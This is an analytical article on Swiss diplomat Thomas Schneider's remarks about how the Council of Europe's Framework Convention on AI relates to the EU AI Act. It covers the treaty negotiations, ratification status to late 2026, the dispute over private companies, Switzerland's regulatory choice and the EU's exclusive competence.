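# Thomas Schneider on how the Council of Europe's AI convention relates to the EU AI Act

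## What are the convention and the AI Act, and what was Schneider's role?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the convention") is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Artificial Intelligence Act ("the AI Act") is the European Union's law on selling and using AI systems. Both texts were developed from 2021 to 2024, and many of the same governments worked on both. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat, chaired the committee that negotiated the convention and has since spoken at several public events about how it relates to the AI Act.

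When the EU ratified the convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies by implementing the AI Act. So anyone who wants to know what the convention will mean for a company in the EU has to look at the Act first.

### Two organisations and two kinds of law

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that applies it. It was founded in 1949, before any of the EU's forerunners. Its members include all 27 EU countries, as well as non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Turkey and Ukraine. Its highest body is the Committee of Ministers. People often confuse the Council of Europe with two EU bodies, the European Council (the heads of state and government) and the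 Council of the EU (the ministers who pass laws together with the European Parliament).

The Council of Europe's committees draft treaties, and each government decides whether to join them. The organisation cannot legislate for its members. The EU can pass laws in the fields where its member states have given it that power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council of the EU amend and adopt it.

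The two therefore differ in legal form. The convention is a framework treaty, which obliges the states that join to reach certain results but lets them choose the means, which may be a new statute, an existing one or an administrative measure. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without a national law to implement it. If a firm sells software for ranking job applicants to employers in France, the AI Act itself sets the firm's obligations, and an authority can fine it for breaching them. If it sells the software in Norway, the convention, once in force, will oblige the Norwegian state to ensure that applicants' rights are protected, and the firm's obligations will depend on the law Norway chooses to apply. In some countries a treaty becomes part of domestic law as soon as the state is bound by it, but without a statute, courts can usually make only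 limited use of provisions as general as the convention's.

### The convention

The convention aims to keep all activities in an AI system's life, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, slides for a conference in Luxembourg, Schneider (2024) explained that the negotiators meant neither to create new substantive rights nor to weaken existing ones in any country. They wanted people's existing protections to apply when AI is developed or used. The convention therefore sets out general principles, such as transparency and non-discrimination, and requires risk assessments, as well as remedies for people harmed by AI systems.

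The convention's parties are states and the EU. Their duties are firmest for public authorities and for companies acting on a public authority's behalf. For other private actors, each party must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it declares how it will do so. The declarations in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, show how much discretion this gives the parties. Norway undertook to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine promised unspecified "other appropriate measures". The EU said it would use the AI Act and added that other EU law might contribute.

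According to Digital Watch's web page on the negotiations, *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly criticised this latitude in April 2024, noting that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. The Assembly still welcomed the draft, and called on states to recognise, when they ratified, that the convention applied in full to private actors.

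Countries outside the Council of Europe can also join the convention. The negotiators wanted a global treaty, and Schneider's slides show that Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay took part, along with the Holy See. Each of them may sign. Once the convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers can invite other countries to join.

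### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for AI systems across the EU's single market. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to spare companies from having to follow 27 different sets of national rules. Much of its method comes from product-safety law, the rules that products such as machines and toys must meet before and after they go on sale. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones.

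The AI Act binds the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, importers, distributors, and organisations that use the systems in their work, including public authorities. A company outside the EU falls under the Act if it sells into the EU. The Act applies to countries because they are EU members, so they do not join it separately as they would a treaty. National authorities enforce most of it, and the Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The rules for those models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

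The convention has no comparable enforcement system. A Conference of the Parties will monitor how states carry it out, but no authority will be able to fine a company for breaching it.

### The two timelines

The Council of Europe took up the subject before the EU did. From 2019 to 2021, its Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence studied whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. But the EU produced the first legal text. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, a year before the Council of Europe's new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) first met to negotiate the treaty. By Digital Watch's count, the CAI met twice in 2022, six times in 2023 and twice in 2024.

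| Date | AI Act | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | The ad hoc committee is still at work |
| December 2021 | | The ad hoc committee adopts possible elements of a legal framework |
| 4 April 2022 | | The CAI meets for the first time, in Rome |
| 30 June 2022 | | A first "zero draft" goes out |
| January 2023 | | Negotiations begin in the CAI |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | The CAI publishes the draft that emerged from its second reading |
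| March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act (13 March) | The CAI agrees on the text (14 March) |
| May 2024 | The Council of the EU gives final approval (21 May) | The Committee of Ministers adopts the convention (17 May) |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | |
| 5 September 2024 | | The convention opens for signature in Vilnius, and the EU signs |
| 15 May 2026 | | The EU ratifies |
| 2 August 2026 | The rules on AI models become enforceable | |
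| 28 October 2026 | | Bosnia and Herzegovina ratifies |

The Parliament's vote on the Act and the CAI's agreement on the convention came one day apart in spring 2024, but the order of the earlier steps probably mattered more. The treaty negotiators could compare their drafts with the Commission's proposal for the Act from their first meeting, and EU legislators had settled the Act's substance by the time the negotiators began their last reading. It was therefore much easier to fit the convention to the Act than the Act to the convention, and the Commission, which negotiated for the EU, made use of this.

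The two followed different paths after 2024. The Act needed no further consent and took effect on a fixed date, with its duties starting in stages. The convention could not take effect until governments ratified it.

### Where the convention stands now

As of early December 2026 the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and it has two.

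The EU was the first to ratify, depositing its ratification in Chișinău, Moldova, during a session of the Committee of Ministers on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Its ratification counts towards the five the treaty requires, which can come from any signatories, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is a member state, followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), the monthly list that its Treaty Office keeps. The November list has no further ratification of the convention, and the Treaty Office's front page showed none on 2 December.

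The convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the last of the three came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Signatures have been easier to get than ratifications. A signature expresses a government's intention to join, but the treaty binds it only once it ratifies. Nine states, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel, signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, as did the EU. A year later Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries and the EU. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania have signed since, and the Council of Europe put the total at 21 when Albania signed in June 2026. The signatories are 15 member states of the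 organisation, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU.

Other totals are in circulation, usually because of the EU, which signed as one party, so no member country is listed under its own name. Schneider's slides give 36 countries for the first day because he added all 27 EU members to the nine other states. The same method would now give 47. His figure is a fair guide to how many countries the treaty may one day cover, but it overstates how many governments have signed. None of the 27 can provide one of the five required ratifications while the EU acts for them.

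### Schneider and the chair

Schneider holds the rank of ambassador and works for the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, the government agency responsible for telecoms, media and much of Switzerland's digital policy. He was its director of international relations while he chaired the CAI, from April 2022 to September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum* (2026) lists him as co-director of international affairs at the Office and vice-chair of the Council's Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, so he is still involved in the Council's work on AI.

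Schneider had long experience of chairing international committees and getting governments to agree before he took over the CAI. He headed the Council of Europe's steering committee on media and the information society in 2018 and 2019, according to RegHorizon's short biography, *Thomas Schneider*, and he sat on the bureau of the ad hoc committee that did the preparatory work for the CAI. From 2014 to 2017, he chaired the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. There he negotiated a compromise among governments when the United States gave up its supervision of a central part of that system.

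A chair in such a negotiation runs the meetings, gives delegations the floor and looks for wording that everyone can accept. He does not speak for any of the parties, and it would be a mistake to read Schneider's remarks about the EU's position as the EU's own. Nor did he decide the outcome. In the CAI each Council of Europe member state had one vote, while the EU, the observer states and the civil society groups took part without one. (The EU's lack of a vote was less of a handicap than it sounds, since its members held 27 of the 46.)

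As chair, Schneider also helped draft the convention. According to Digital Watch, he prepared the revised zero draft with the support of the Council of Europe's secretariat. The committee made that draft public in February 2023 and used it as the basis for negotiations. The consolidated draft of July 2023 contained both provisions that delegations had provisionally agreed on and proposals that the chair had drafted. He knew the text in detail, including where the wording had to stay loose because delegations could not agree.

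That makes him a valuable but not disinterested witness to what the negotiators intended. He put more than two years into the convention and wants governments to ratify it. His government also has a stake in it. Switzerland is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. It signed the convention in March 2025 and has yet to ratify it, but the Swiss government has chosen to base its approach to AI on implementing it, as Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported in October. As a first step, the government wants an inventory of where Swiss authorities use AI and what the risks are. It therefore matters a good deal to Switzerland whether a state can meet the convention's requirements without copying the EU's law.

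## What has Schneider said about how the two fit together?

Schneider has talked about the convention far more than about the AI Act, and his remarks on the two together are scattered across slides, talks and interviews from 2024 to 2026. He often starts with the broader question of what kind of rules AI needs, and answers it by comparing AI with engines.

### The engine comparison

At a 2024 meeting on AI governance held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, Schneider said that governments should treat AI the way they treat engines. They set rules for drivers and infrastructure and protect the people whom engines affect, but they do not regulate the engine itself. ITU's *AI Governance Day* quotes him as saying that what counts is "the function of the engine, the effect of the tool".

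In his slides for the Luxembourg conference that November, Schneider added that there is no single "engine law". Thousands of technical, legal and social norms govern engines, and countries have harmonised some of them much more than others. He expected AI to need a similar mix.

The convention and the AI Act are both part of that mix. Schneider listed the Act among the approaches of individual countries, next to the voluntary commitments and executive order in the United States and Britain's efforts to coordinate its regulators. He wrote that these governments want much the same things but use different methods because of their political and institutional cultures. He then asked how much harmonisation or interoperability (rules that work together without being identical) they need, and turned to the convention. On this view, the EU has the Act as its own method and can share the convention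 with countries that use other methods.

He discussed engines again at the AI summit in Delhi on 20 February 2026. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he says that countries have harmonised the rules for airlines much more than for cars, because the airline industry is global. Cars can drive on the left in one country and on the right in another.

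In his slides, Schneider also says where the comparison fails. Engines are physical objects, whereas people can copy AI systems and data and use them anywhere, and the systems change over time. This is a little hard to reconcile with the example of cars, because if AI crosses borders more easily than aircraft do, the comparison seems to call for rules at least as uniform as those for aviation, which the convention does not provide. He would probably reply that the need for uniform rules depends on the use, since he has argued throughout for rules that fit the context. For example, software that flies a plane may need a worldwide standard even if software that sorts welfare claims does not.

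The comparison also does not show how any two norms fit together. A rule on brakes and a rule on drink-driving can both apply without conflict, but two rules on the same brakes may conflict. Schneider did not, in any of the three talks, group the Act with the rules for building engines and the convention with the rules that protect bystanders. That division would be natural but imprecise, because the Act also aims to protect fundamental rights.

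### What the convention is for

Schneider has been more specific about the convention's purpose, which is to apply existing rights to AI. At the ITU meeting, he said the drafters had not wanted "to reinvent the wheel" by creating new ones. His slides describe the task as finding the "delta", the part of the problem that existing rules do not cover.

Suppose a bank's software turns down loan applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. In most democracies the applicants already have a right not to suffer discrimination, but they may have no way of knowing that software made the decision, or on what grounds. The safeguards Schneider listed address this by requiring that someone document the relevant information and make it available, that it be sufficient for people to contest the decision, and that they be able to complain to an authority.

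He compared the two texts in an interview with the Italian news agency ANSA (2024), published on 23 February, three weeks before the CAI agreed on the convention. "Unlike the AI Act", he said, the draft convention "is addressed only to States, not private actors". He meant that only states would bear legal duties under the convention. It could still affect companies through those states, and he told ANSA that delegations were still debating how far it could oblige states to regulate the private sector.

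In the same article, the agency calls the convention and the Act "two very different legal instruments" that share an approach. It does not quote Schneider as saying this, so the description is weak evidence of what he thinks.

He also did not contrast the Act, as product-safety law, with the convention, as human rights law, in that interview or in his slides and talks. He came closest on 15 December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, when a Caribbean official asked how other countries could join. Schneider replied that the Council of Europe "has got nothing to do with the European Union" and has "no economic component". He was explaining how the two organisations differ, and he did not extend the point to their laws. The machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #59 The 1st international treaty on AI* (2024) puts the Australian ambassador's opening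 answer under Schneider's name, but the reply quoted here is almost certainly Schneider's, since the speaker is chairing the session and calls on the next person.

### Why he wanted a global treaty

The negotiators could have written a treaty mainly for Europe. It would have relied much more on the European Convention on Human Rights and the case law of its court, which do not bind countries such as Canada and Japan. On 19 June 2024, a month after the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention, Schneider described the "hard fights" over this choice while moderating a session at EuroDIG, a yearly European forum on internet governance. According to the transcript in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), he and the Council of Europe's secretariat favoured a global treaty because most AI systems come from countries outside the EU, and many from outside Europe.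 He said the negotiating countries had shared values "but different ways in implementing them".

He had made the same case during the negotiations. In Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, an early 2024 article, he argued that other countries would have little reason to sign a treaty that considered only Europe's interests, and that Europe would then remain a "closed club". He also said that the Council of Europe had commissioned him to take a global approach. Swissinfo read the committee's terms of reference more narrowly. The terms required "a global view of the subject" and consultation with international partners, but did not say that as many countries as possible should sign. His own slides list a "global instrument" as part of the mandate. The disagreement mattered because NGOs partly blamed him for a draft they considered watered down and too friendly to the United States.

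Schneider's best evidence for the global approach is an older treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime. At the Internet Governance Forum, he said that it had around 70 parties, and that well over a hundred countries were in contact with the Council of Europe about it and had adopted at least some of its elements. A treaty can therefore influence the laws of countries that never join it.

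The global approach made the convention less specific. Mario Hernández Ramos, a law professor who led Spain's delegation, said at EuroDIG that his side had wanted a specific bill of rights for AI. But some governments did not want detailed international rules before they had national ones, and general principles were the only way to keep their support.

It is too early to say whether the concessions were worthwhile. A purely European text would probably not have attracted the five signatures from outside the Council of Europe, but none of those states has ratified. Swissinfo considered American ratification almost impossible because it needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Schneider said at the time that he did not know whether the United States would even sign, but that its participation in the negotiations mattered to other countries.

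### The "what" and the "how"

The convention had to be general because it was written for so many legal systems. At the end of the EuroDIG session, Schneider said it is clear about the "what", meaning the obligations, and leaves states "quite an option in the how". In Delhi he explained that this lets states build the principles into their existing institutions and legal traditions, so that their systems become interoperable without becoming identical.

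At the Internet Governance Forum, Schneider gave another reason for the general wording. He said the convention should last ten years or, he hoped, twenty, so the detail has to go into documents that are easier to revise, such as HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's non-binding method for assessing an AI system's effects.

Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz challenged this at EuroDIG, asking what a binding treaty adds if states may choose the means and may even leave matters to self-regulation by companies. Schneider used disinformation as an example in his reply, asking whether people would really want a treaty that obliged states to regulate by law what the media may present as true. He said the EU has some laws that go in that direction, but in Switzerland it would be impossible for the state to tell the media what is right or wrong.

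That is a fair reason for leaving the "how" open where democracies disagree about the proper role of the state, but it is less convincing for duties they mostly agree on, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine. Benedek also asked about those duties.

In his own answer to Benedek, Hernández Ramos said that the 27 EU countries did not need to implement the convention separately because the AI Act would do it for them, and that they therefore had "no problems" with the private sector. Schneider disagreed, just before he raised disinformation. He said that EU countries have to implement the Act together with the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the Media Freedom Act, and that from what he understood this was "a little bit of a struggle". He allowed only that they might be "slightly ahead of others".

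Schneider was talking about the workload and did not dispute that the Act could implement the convention. But because the EU relies on the Act to apply the convention to companies, slow enforcement of the Act will weaken the convention too. In closing, he said that both texts "now exist on paper" and that making them work would be at least as complex as writing them.

### Who called the two instruments complementary?

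Schneider has used the word "complementary" about the convention, but not specifically about its relation to the AI Act. Two instruments are complementary if they serve different purposes and people can apply them together.

In his Luxembourg slides, Schneider wrote that the CAI's mandate was for a treaty "complementary to existing and future standards". That phrase is broad enough to include the Act, but he did not mention the Act there. Later in the slides he called the finished convention complementary to existing international standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and said that it aims to fill any legal gaps that new technology has opened. In Delhi, again without naming the Act, he said that many more norms, binding and non-binding, would have to complement the convention, and he hoped that they would be "at least coherent in their logic and spirit".

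Hernández Ramos made the claim explicitly, telling the EuroDIG session that "these two instruments are complementary." He said the Act was mainly concerned with fundamental rights, while the convention also dealt with democracy and the rule of law. He added that in the EU the Act would cover the private sector, on which the convention was weaker. He also said there would have been no convention without the Act, a claim Canada's delegate flatly rejected.

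The transcript is machine-made, like the one from the Internet Governance Forum, but here it is clear that someone other than Schneider made the claim, because the speaker thanks "Thomas" for the invitation just before making it. Schneider's reply addressed the speaker's point about democracy but not the one about the Act. Readers could easily credit Schneider with the claim because he was moderating and the session's official "messages" include a line that the convention and the Act complement each other. But EuroDIG has reporters write these messages, which should reflect a rough consensus with the audience.

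Schneider sees the convention and the Act as parts of a larger body of rules, and he wants the convention to connect different legal systems. This commits him to less than Hernández Ramos's claim, though he may well agree with it and has said nothing that contradicts it.

### The Swiss choice

One person at EuroDIG asked whether the order should be the reverse of what Hernández Ramos had described. Many countries, including Switzerland, have no equivalent of the AI Act, so for them the convention would come first and a detailed law later, if at all. The Swiss government, which Schneider represents, has since taken that route.

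In November 2023 the Swiss government, the Federal Council, commissioned a study of ways to regulate AI that would be compatible with both the convention and the Act. The foreign ministry and Schneider's employer, the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), led the study. OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation*, published on 12 February 2025, set out three options.

| Option | What Switzerland would do | Main consequences |
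|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | Change the law sector by sector, with no general AI rules | No coordinated federal approach to problems that cut across sectors |
| Ratify the convention | Adopt coordinated rules, for example on transparency and risk assessment | With minimum implementation, heavier duties for the state than for companies; with fuller implementation, similar duties for both |
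| Ratify the convention and follow the AI Act | Also adopt risk-based rules for products with AI components | The same conditions for Swiss firms as for EU firms and perhaps easier access to the EU market, but a high level of regulation |

Each option goes further than the one before. So in OFCOM's scheme, the AI Act is one demanding way to carry out the convention, but a state can ratify the convention without it.

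The Federal Council chose the second option the same day. It decided to ratify the convention, change the law sector by sector where possible, and reserve general rules for central areas that affect fundamental rights.

Schneider defended this decision in a 2026 interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). The interviewer contrasted the Swiss preference for sectoral rules with the EU's single law for all sectors, and asked about the opportunities and risks. In the machine-translated English of SATW's *Geneva as a stage*, he called the Swiss approach "a middle way" and said that the convention also establishes international interoperability. He did not say what the approach was midway between, but it was the middle one of the three options.

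He also said that the bill the government was preparing would deal mainly with the public sector, and would bind private companies where protecting fundamental rights requires it, for example on transparency. That sounds closer to the minimum version of the second option than to the fuller one. The Federal Office of Justice is drafting the bill, while OFCOM works with industry on codes of conduct and other voluntary measures. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* confirms this division of labour.

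The promised interoperability should make cooperation between governments easier, because Swiss law and EU law will rest on the same principles. It does much less for a Swiss company that sells recruitment software to employers in France. The company has to comply with the AI Act whatever Switzerland ratifies, and the convention contains no promise that EU authorities will accept Swiss checks on the software. That is a matter for a separate agreement between Switzerland and the EU on recognising each other's product assessments. OFCOM stressed that this agreement and its interplay with the Act are important for Swiss business.

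The Swiss bill is also running late. When Schneider spoke to SATW, the government planned to have a draft ready by the end of 2026 for consultation, the stage at which cantons, parties and interest groups comment. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council reviewed the work, which Inside IT described as combining binding measures with guidelines and voluntary commitments. The consultation on the binding part should now begin in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*. Parliament will consider the bill only after that, so Switzerland is unlikely to provide one of the three ratifications the convention still needs any time soon.

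## How did the European Commission secure a treaty compatible with the AI Act?

Switzerland could work out how to apply the convention after the text was finished, but the EU was writing its own AI law during the negotiations and wanted to make sure the treaty would not contradict that law.

### Why the Commission negotiated for 27 countries

As members of the Council of Europe, EU countries could normally have negotiated for themselves. But under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the EU can conclude a treaty that may affect common EU rules or alter their scope. This power, called exclusive competence, stops member states from taking on treaty duties that clash with EU law.

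In the summer of 2022 the AI Act was still a proposal, but it clearly overlapped with Schneider's zero draft of the convention. Both set rules for designing, developing and using AI, in government and in business. The convention was also likely to affect EU rules already in force, such as those on product safety, data protection and discrimination. On 18 August the European Commission asked the member states for permission to negotiate, in its *Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022).

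Treaties that the EU concludes rank above its ordinary legislation, so if the convention had conflicted with the AI Act, EU courts would have had to read the Act in the light of the convention, and legislators might have had to amend it. The EU also expected to carry out the convention through the Act, as the European Commission pointed out in its blog post *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed*.

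### The pause in autumn 2022

The CAI met on 21–23 September, before the member states had answered the Commission's request. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the EU delegation announced that until the EU had decided on a mandate, the Commission and the member states could not take an official position on the zero draft and could only ask questions. More than half of the CAI's voting members therefore could not negotiate during the first reading.

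The CAI then moved its next plenary from late November to 11–13 January 2023. According to the minutes, a number of delegations had asked for more time because of clashes with other events and the need to coordinate their positions. *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), by Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that followed the talks, instead attributes the postponement to the EU's announcement. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, drew on interviews with participants and concluded that Commission officials had deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate.

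In 2022, civil society groups protested. In a joint statement on the website of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), they accepted that the two texts overlapped but saw no need to stop work on the treaty. They argued that the ministries working on the Act dealt mainly with the internal market, while those working on the convention were responsible for fundamental rights. Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, also argued against waiting for the Act, calling the treaty talks "In parallel, complementary and urgent" in a tweet quoted by Global Partners Digital.

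The postponement caused a delay of only seven weeks, but the timetable slipped again later. The draft was originally due in November 2023, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's note *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022). Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) reported that the CAI had cancelled the September plenary meant to endorse the final text, and that the treaty's timetable now matched the Act's. The CAI finished in March 2024, three months after the EU's political agreement on the Act.

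### What the member states asked for

On 7 October 2022, the Czech presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a compromise text, the Council's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). The attached draft negotiating directives required the Commission to aim for a convention "compatible with the proposed artificial intelligence act". The convention's provisions had to be fully consistent with the Act's, "taking into account future developments in the legislative process", so the Commission would have to adjust its negotiating aims in Strasbourg whenever legislators changed the Act.

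Member states disagreed about national security, which the zero draft covered and which they wanted to keep out of the Act. The presidency offered them two options:

- **Option A** stated that national security was the sole responsibility of each member state. It did not require the convention to have the same scope as the Act, and it acknowledged that part of the subject might fall within the member states' own powers.
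- **Option B** required the convention to match the Act "including as regards the scope", so the Commission would have had to get national security removed from the treaty. It left out the statement on national security and the acknowledgement of shared powers.

Ministers adopted the final decision on 21 November, and its wording follows Option A. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) contains both the statement on national security and the passage on shared powers. The final directives are in a separate addendum, so the decision alone does not show whether ministers also kept Option A's wording on scope.

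In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission called it "legally incorrect" to limit its authority to matters of exclusive EU competence. It added that, judging by the zero draft, the entire convention might fall under that competence anyway.

Option A formally prevailed, but the resulting treaty was what Option B would have produced. Hoxtell reports that the Commission never received a mandate to include national security. The United States wanted to include it so that governments with poor human rights records could not join the treaty while exempting their security services. The United States conceded when the EU and others would not change their position.

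### From the zero draft to the final text

The zero draft looked more like the AI Act than the final convention does. It set principles for all AI systems and added measures for the public sector and for systems that posed "significant" or "unacceptable" risks. According to the Council of Europe's minutes, the draft called for objective criteria to identify systems with significant risks. It also defined practices that governments might prohibit, such as some kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring, and allowed for a ban or moratorium on others.

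But a treaty that resembled the Act could still have conflicted with it. If the treaty had included its own list of prohibited practices, negotiators in Strasbourg would have had to match every change that legislators in Brussels made to the Act's list, or leave the EU with two different sets of bans.

The final convention requires states to match their measures to the severity and probability of harm, and to assess for themselves whether some uses of AI call for a ban or moratorium. It has neither the two risk levels nor a list of suspect practices. Leaving these out removed a possible source of conflict with the Act but weakened the text. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the drafts, finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, including in the approach to risk.

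Other delegations also contributed to this outcome. At the September 2022 meeting, non-European delegations were already asking for a less European text, and others warned against burdening innovation. EU officials could agree because the convention would not weaken the Act. According to Hoxtell, they accepted a more flexible text to get a more global treaty.

### The clauses that make the convention fit

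Other parts of the convention match the Act much more closely, especially the definition of an AI system. Both texts describe a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The wording comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which updated its definition in November 2023. If the definitions had differed, the same program might have counted as AI under the treaty but not under the Act.

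The table compares the October 2022 draft directives with the final convention.

| What the draft directives asked for | What the convention provides |
|---|---|
| Consistency with the AI Act | A shared definition of AI, and exclusions for national security and research |
| Freedom for parties to protect people more | Article 22 allows wider protection |
| Rules for public and private entities | Article 3 covers public authorities in full but gives states a choice on private companies |
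| EU members can apply EU law among themselves | Article 27 provides for this, within the convention's object and purpose |
| The EU can become a party | The EU may sign and ratify |

The convention and the Act have similar exclusions, but the convention leaves out activities "related to" the protection of national security, while the Act exempts only systems that serve national security exclusively. If a company sells the same face-recognition software to an intelligence agency and a police force, the Act may apply even where the convention does not. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

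Differences of this kind do no harm because Article 22 makes the convention a minimum standard. The EU can be stricter without breaching it, so a conflict can arise only where EU law protects people less than the convention requires.

Article 27 is a disconnection clause. It lets EU countries follow EU rules in their dealings with one another, while the convention still applies in full between them and other parties. It makes little difference at present because no EU country is a party in its own right.

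The convention's principles are "fully consistent and aligned with the objectives of the AI Act", according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

### Complementarity or alignment

That word "aligned" touches on a dispute in the negotiations. Aligning two instruments means drafting one to match the other, while complementary instruments need only work side by side. David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, told the EuroDIG session in June 2024 that "complementarity versus alignment" had come up throughout the talks. He saw his job as keeping the convention usable for as many countries as possible. He had often argued that an international treaty did not need the AI Act, and this "didn't necessarily please the European Commission". He also said that a European body of law was of no interest to Canada when it signed an international treaty.

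Hernández Ramos thought the convention had to wait for the Act, because EU countries could only then accept a treaty that left other governments more freedom in how they treated private companies.

Hernández Ramos's account fits the course of the talks better than Fairchild's. EU members held most of the votes, and they would not take positions until they had agreed on a mandate tied to the Act. Fairchild was right that international law did not require the treaty to wait, and several countries negotiated without an AI law of their own. But he also acknowledged that the EU "could dominate, in a way, the conversation substantively", since the United States had no comparable legislation and Canada was still working on its own. The delegations ended up concentrating on what they could all accept, which he called "perhaps reductive".

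### The dispute over private companies

The Commission had less success on private companies. It wanted the convention to cover them by default, with an opt-out for states that objected, a model civil society groups also preferred. In the version Swissinfo described in early 2024, a state could exempt its companies only temporarily, and the parties would review the arrangement after a few years.

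The United States wanted an opt-in, under which the convention would cover public bodies and each government would decide whether to extend it to companies. Euractiv quoted an American proposal from mid-2023 that would have let a state declare "the extent to which this Convention shall apply" beyond its own use of AI. Canada, Japan, Britain and the Swiss delegation supported the opt-in.

American negotiators held their position partly because Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Biden administration could give orders to federal agencies but had little power over companies' use of AI. Governments on the American side also argued that such treaties traditionally protect people from the state, not from private parties. Marc Rotenberg of CAIDP replied that with AI, private companies pose the greatest threat.

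Appearances also mattered, because an opt-out would have required Washington to announce that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty, while an opt-in let it leave them exempt by doing nothing.

The compromise in Article 3 is closer to the American proposal, but governments must still address the risks from private companies and declare how they will do so. Hoxtell regards the compromise as a victory for the opt-in and credits the Commission with the compulsory declaration.

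The result left the convention just as compatible with the Act, since the EU could still cover companies through its own law. But the Commission could demand less of governments outside the EU, which can join the convention without holding their companies to anything like the Act's standards.

### Was the chair neutral?

Some participants accused the chair, Schneider, of favouring the United States. Swissinfo cited a Euractiv report in which unnamed sources said that he and the Council of Europe's secretariat "were not neutral throughout the negotiations". The sources accused them of promoting the arguments of the United States and other observer countries while setting aside opposing ones. Euractiv had also suggested that Switzerland stood to gain from a diplomatic success because Alain Berset, a former Swiss minister, was a candidate for Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

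Schneider called the charge of bias unfair, telling Swissinfo, "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention." He said he acted as a moderator and was not allowed to express his own opinion. When in doubt, he said, he would rather include a proposed amendment, even if he was sure it could not win a majority. He also said he and Berset had spoken two or three times in 13 years.

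The Swiss delegation's support for the opt-in is weak evidence against Schneider, because someone else could have argued Switzerland's case. The participants' list in the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) names a second Swiss ambassador, Roger Dubach of the foreign ministry, at the September 2022 meeting, although it does not show who spoke for Switzerland.

Outsiders cannot easily check the accusation because its sources are anonymous and governments drafted the treaty behind closed doors. Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for the closed meetings. Schneider defended them, saying delegates needed "an environment they feel comfortable in" to reach a compromise.

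But Schneider, as chair, always wanted the treaty to be global, which gave the United States leverage. Because he wanted American participation, he had good reason to look for wording the US could sign, even if he gave every delegation a fair hearing.

### Who joins, and with how many votes?

The convention's overlap with the Act also strengthened the Commission's case to member states that the treaty fell under exclusive EU competence and that only the EU should join. MLex reported in *EU’s signature of world’s first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* that the Commission and EU countries clashed before the signing over who had the power to sign. The EU signed in September 2024 without its member states.

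In June 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU also ratify the convention alone, as an "EU only" agreement rather than a "mixed" one, which member states would join too. It argued that the AI Act already covered most of the convention's principles and obligations, and that both texts applied to much the same people and activities.

In April 2026, member states accepted that the EU has exclusive competence and that only the Union should become a party, as the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) confirms. The decision also provides that governments will assess any future AI treaty separately, so the Commission cannot assume the same outcome.

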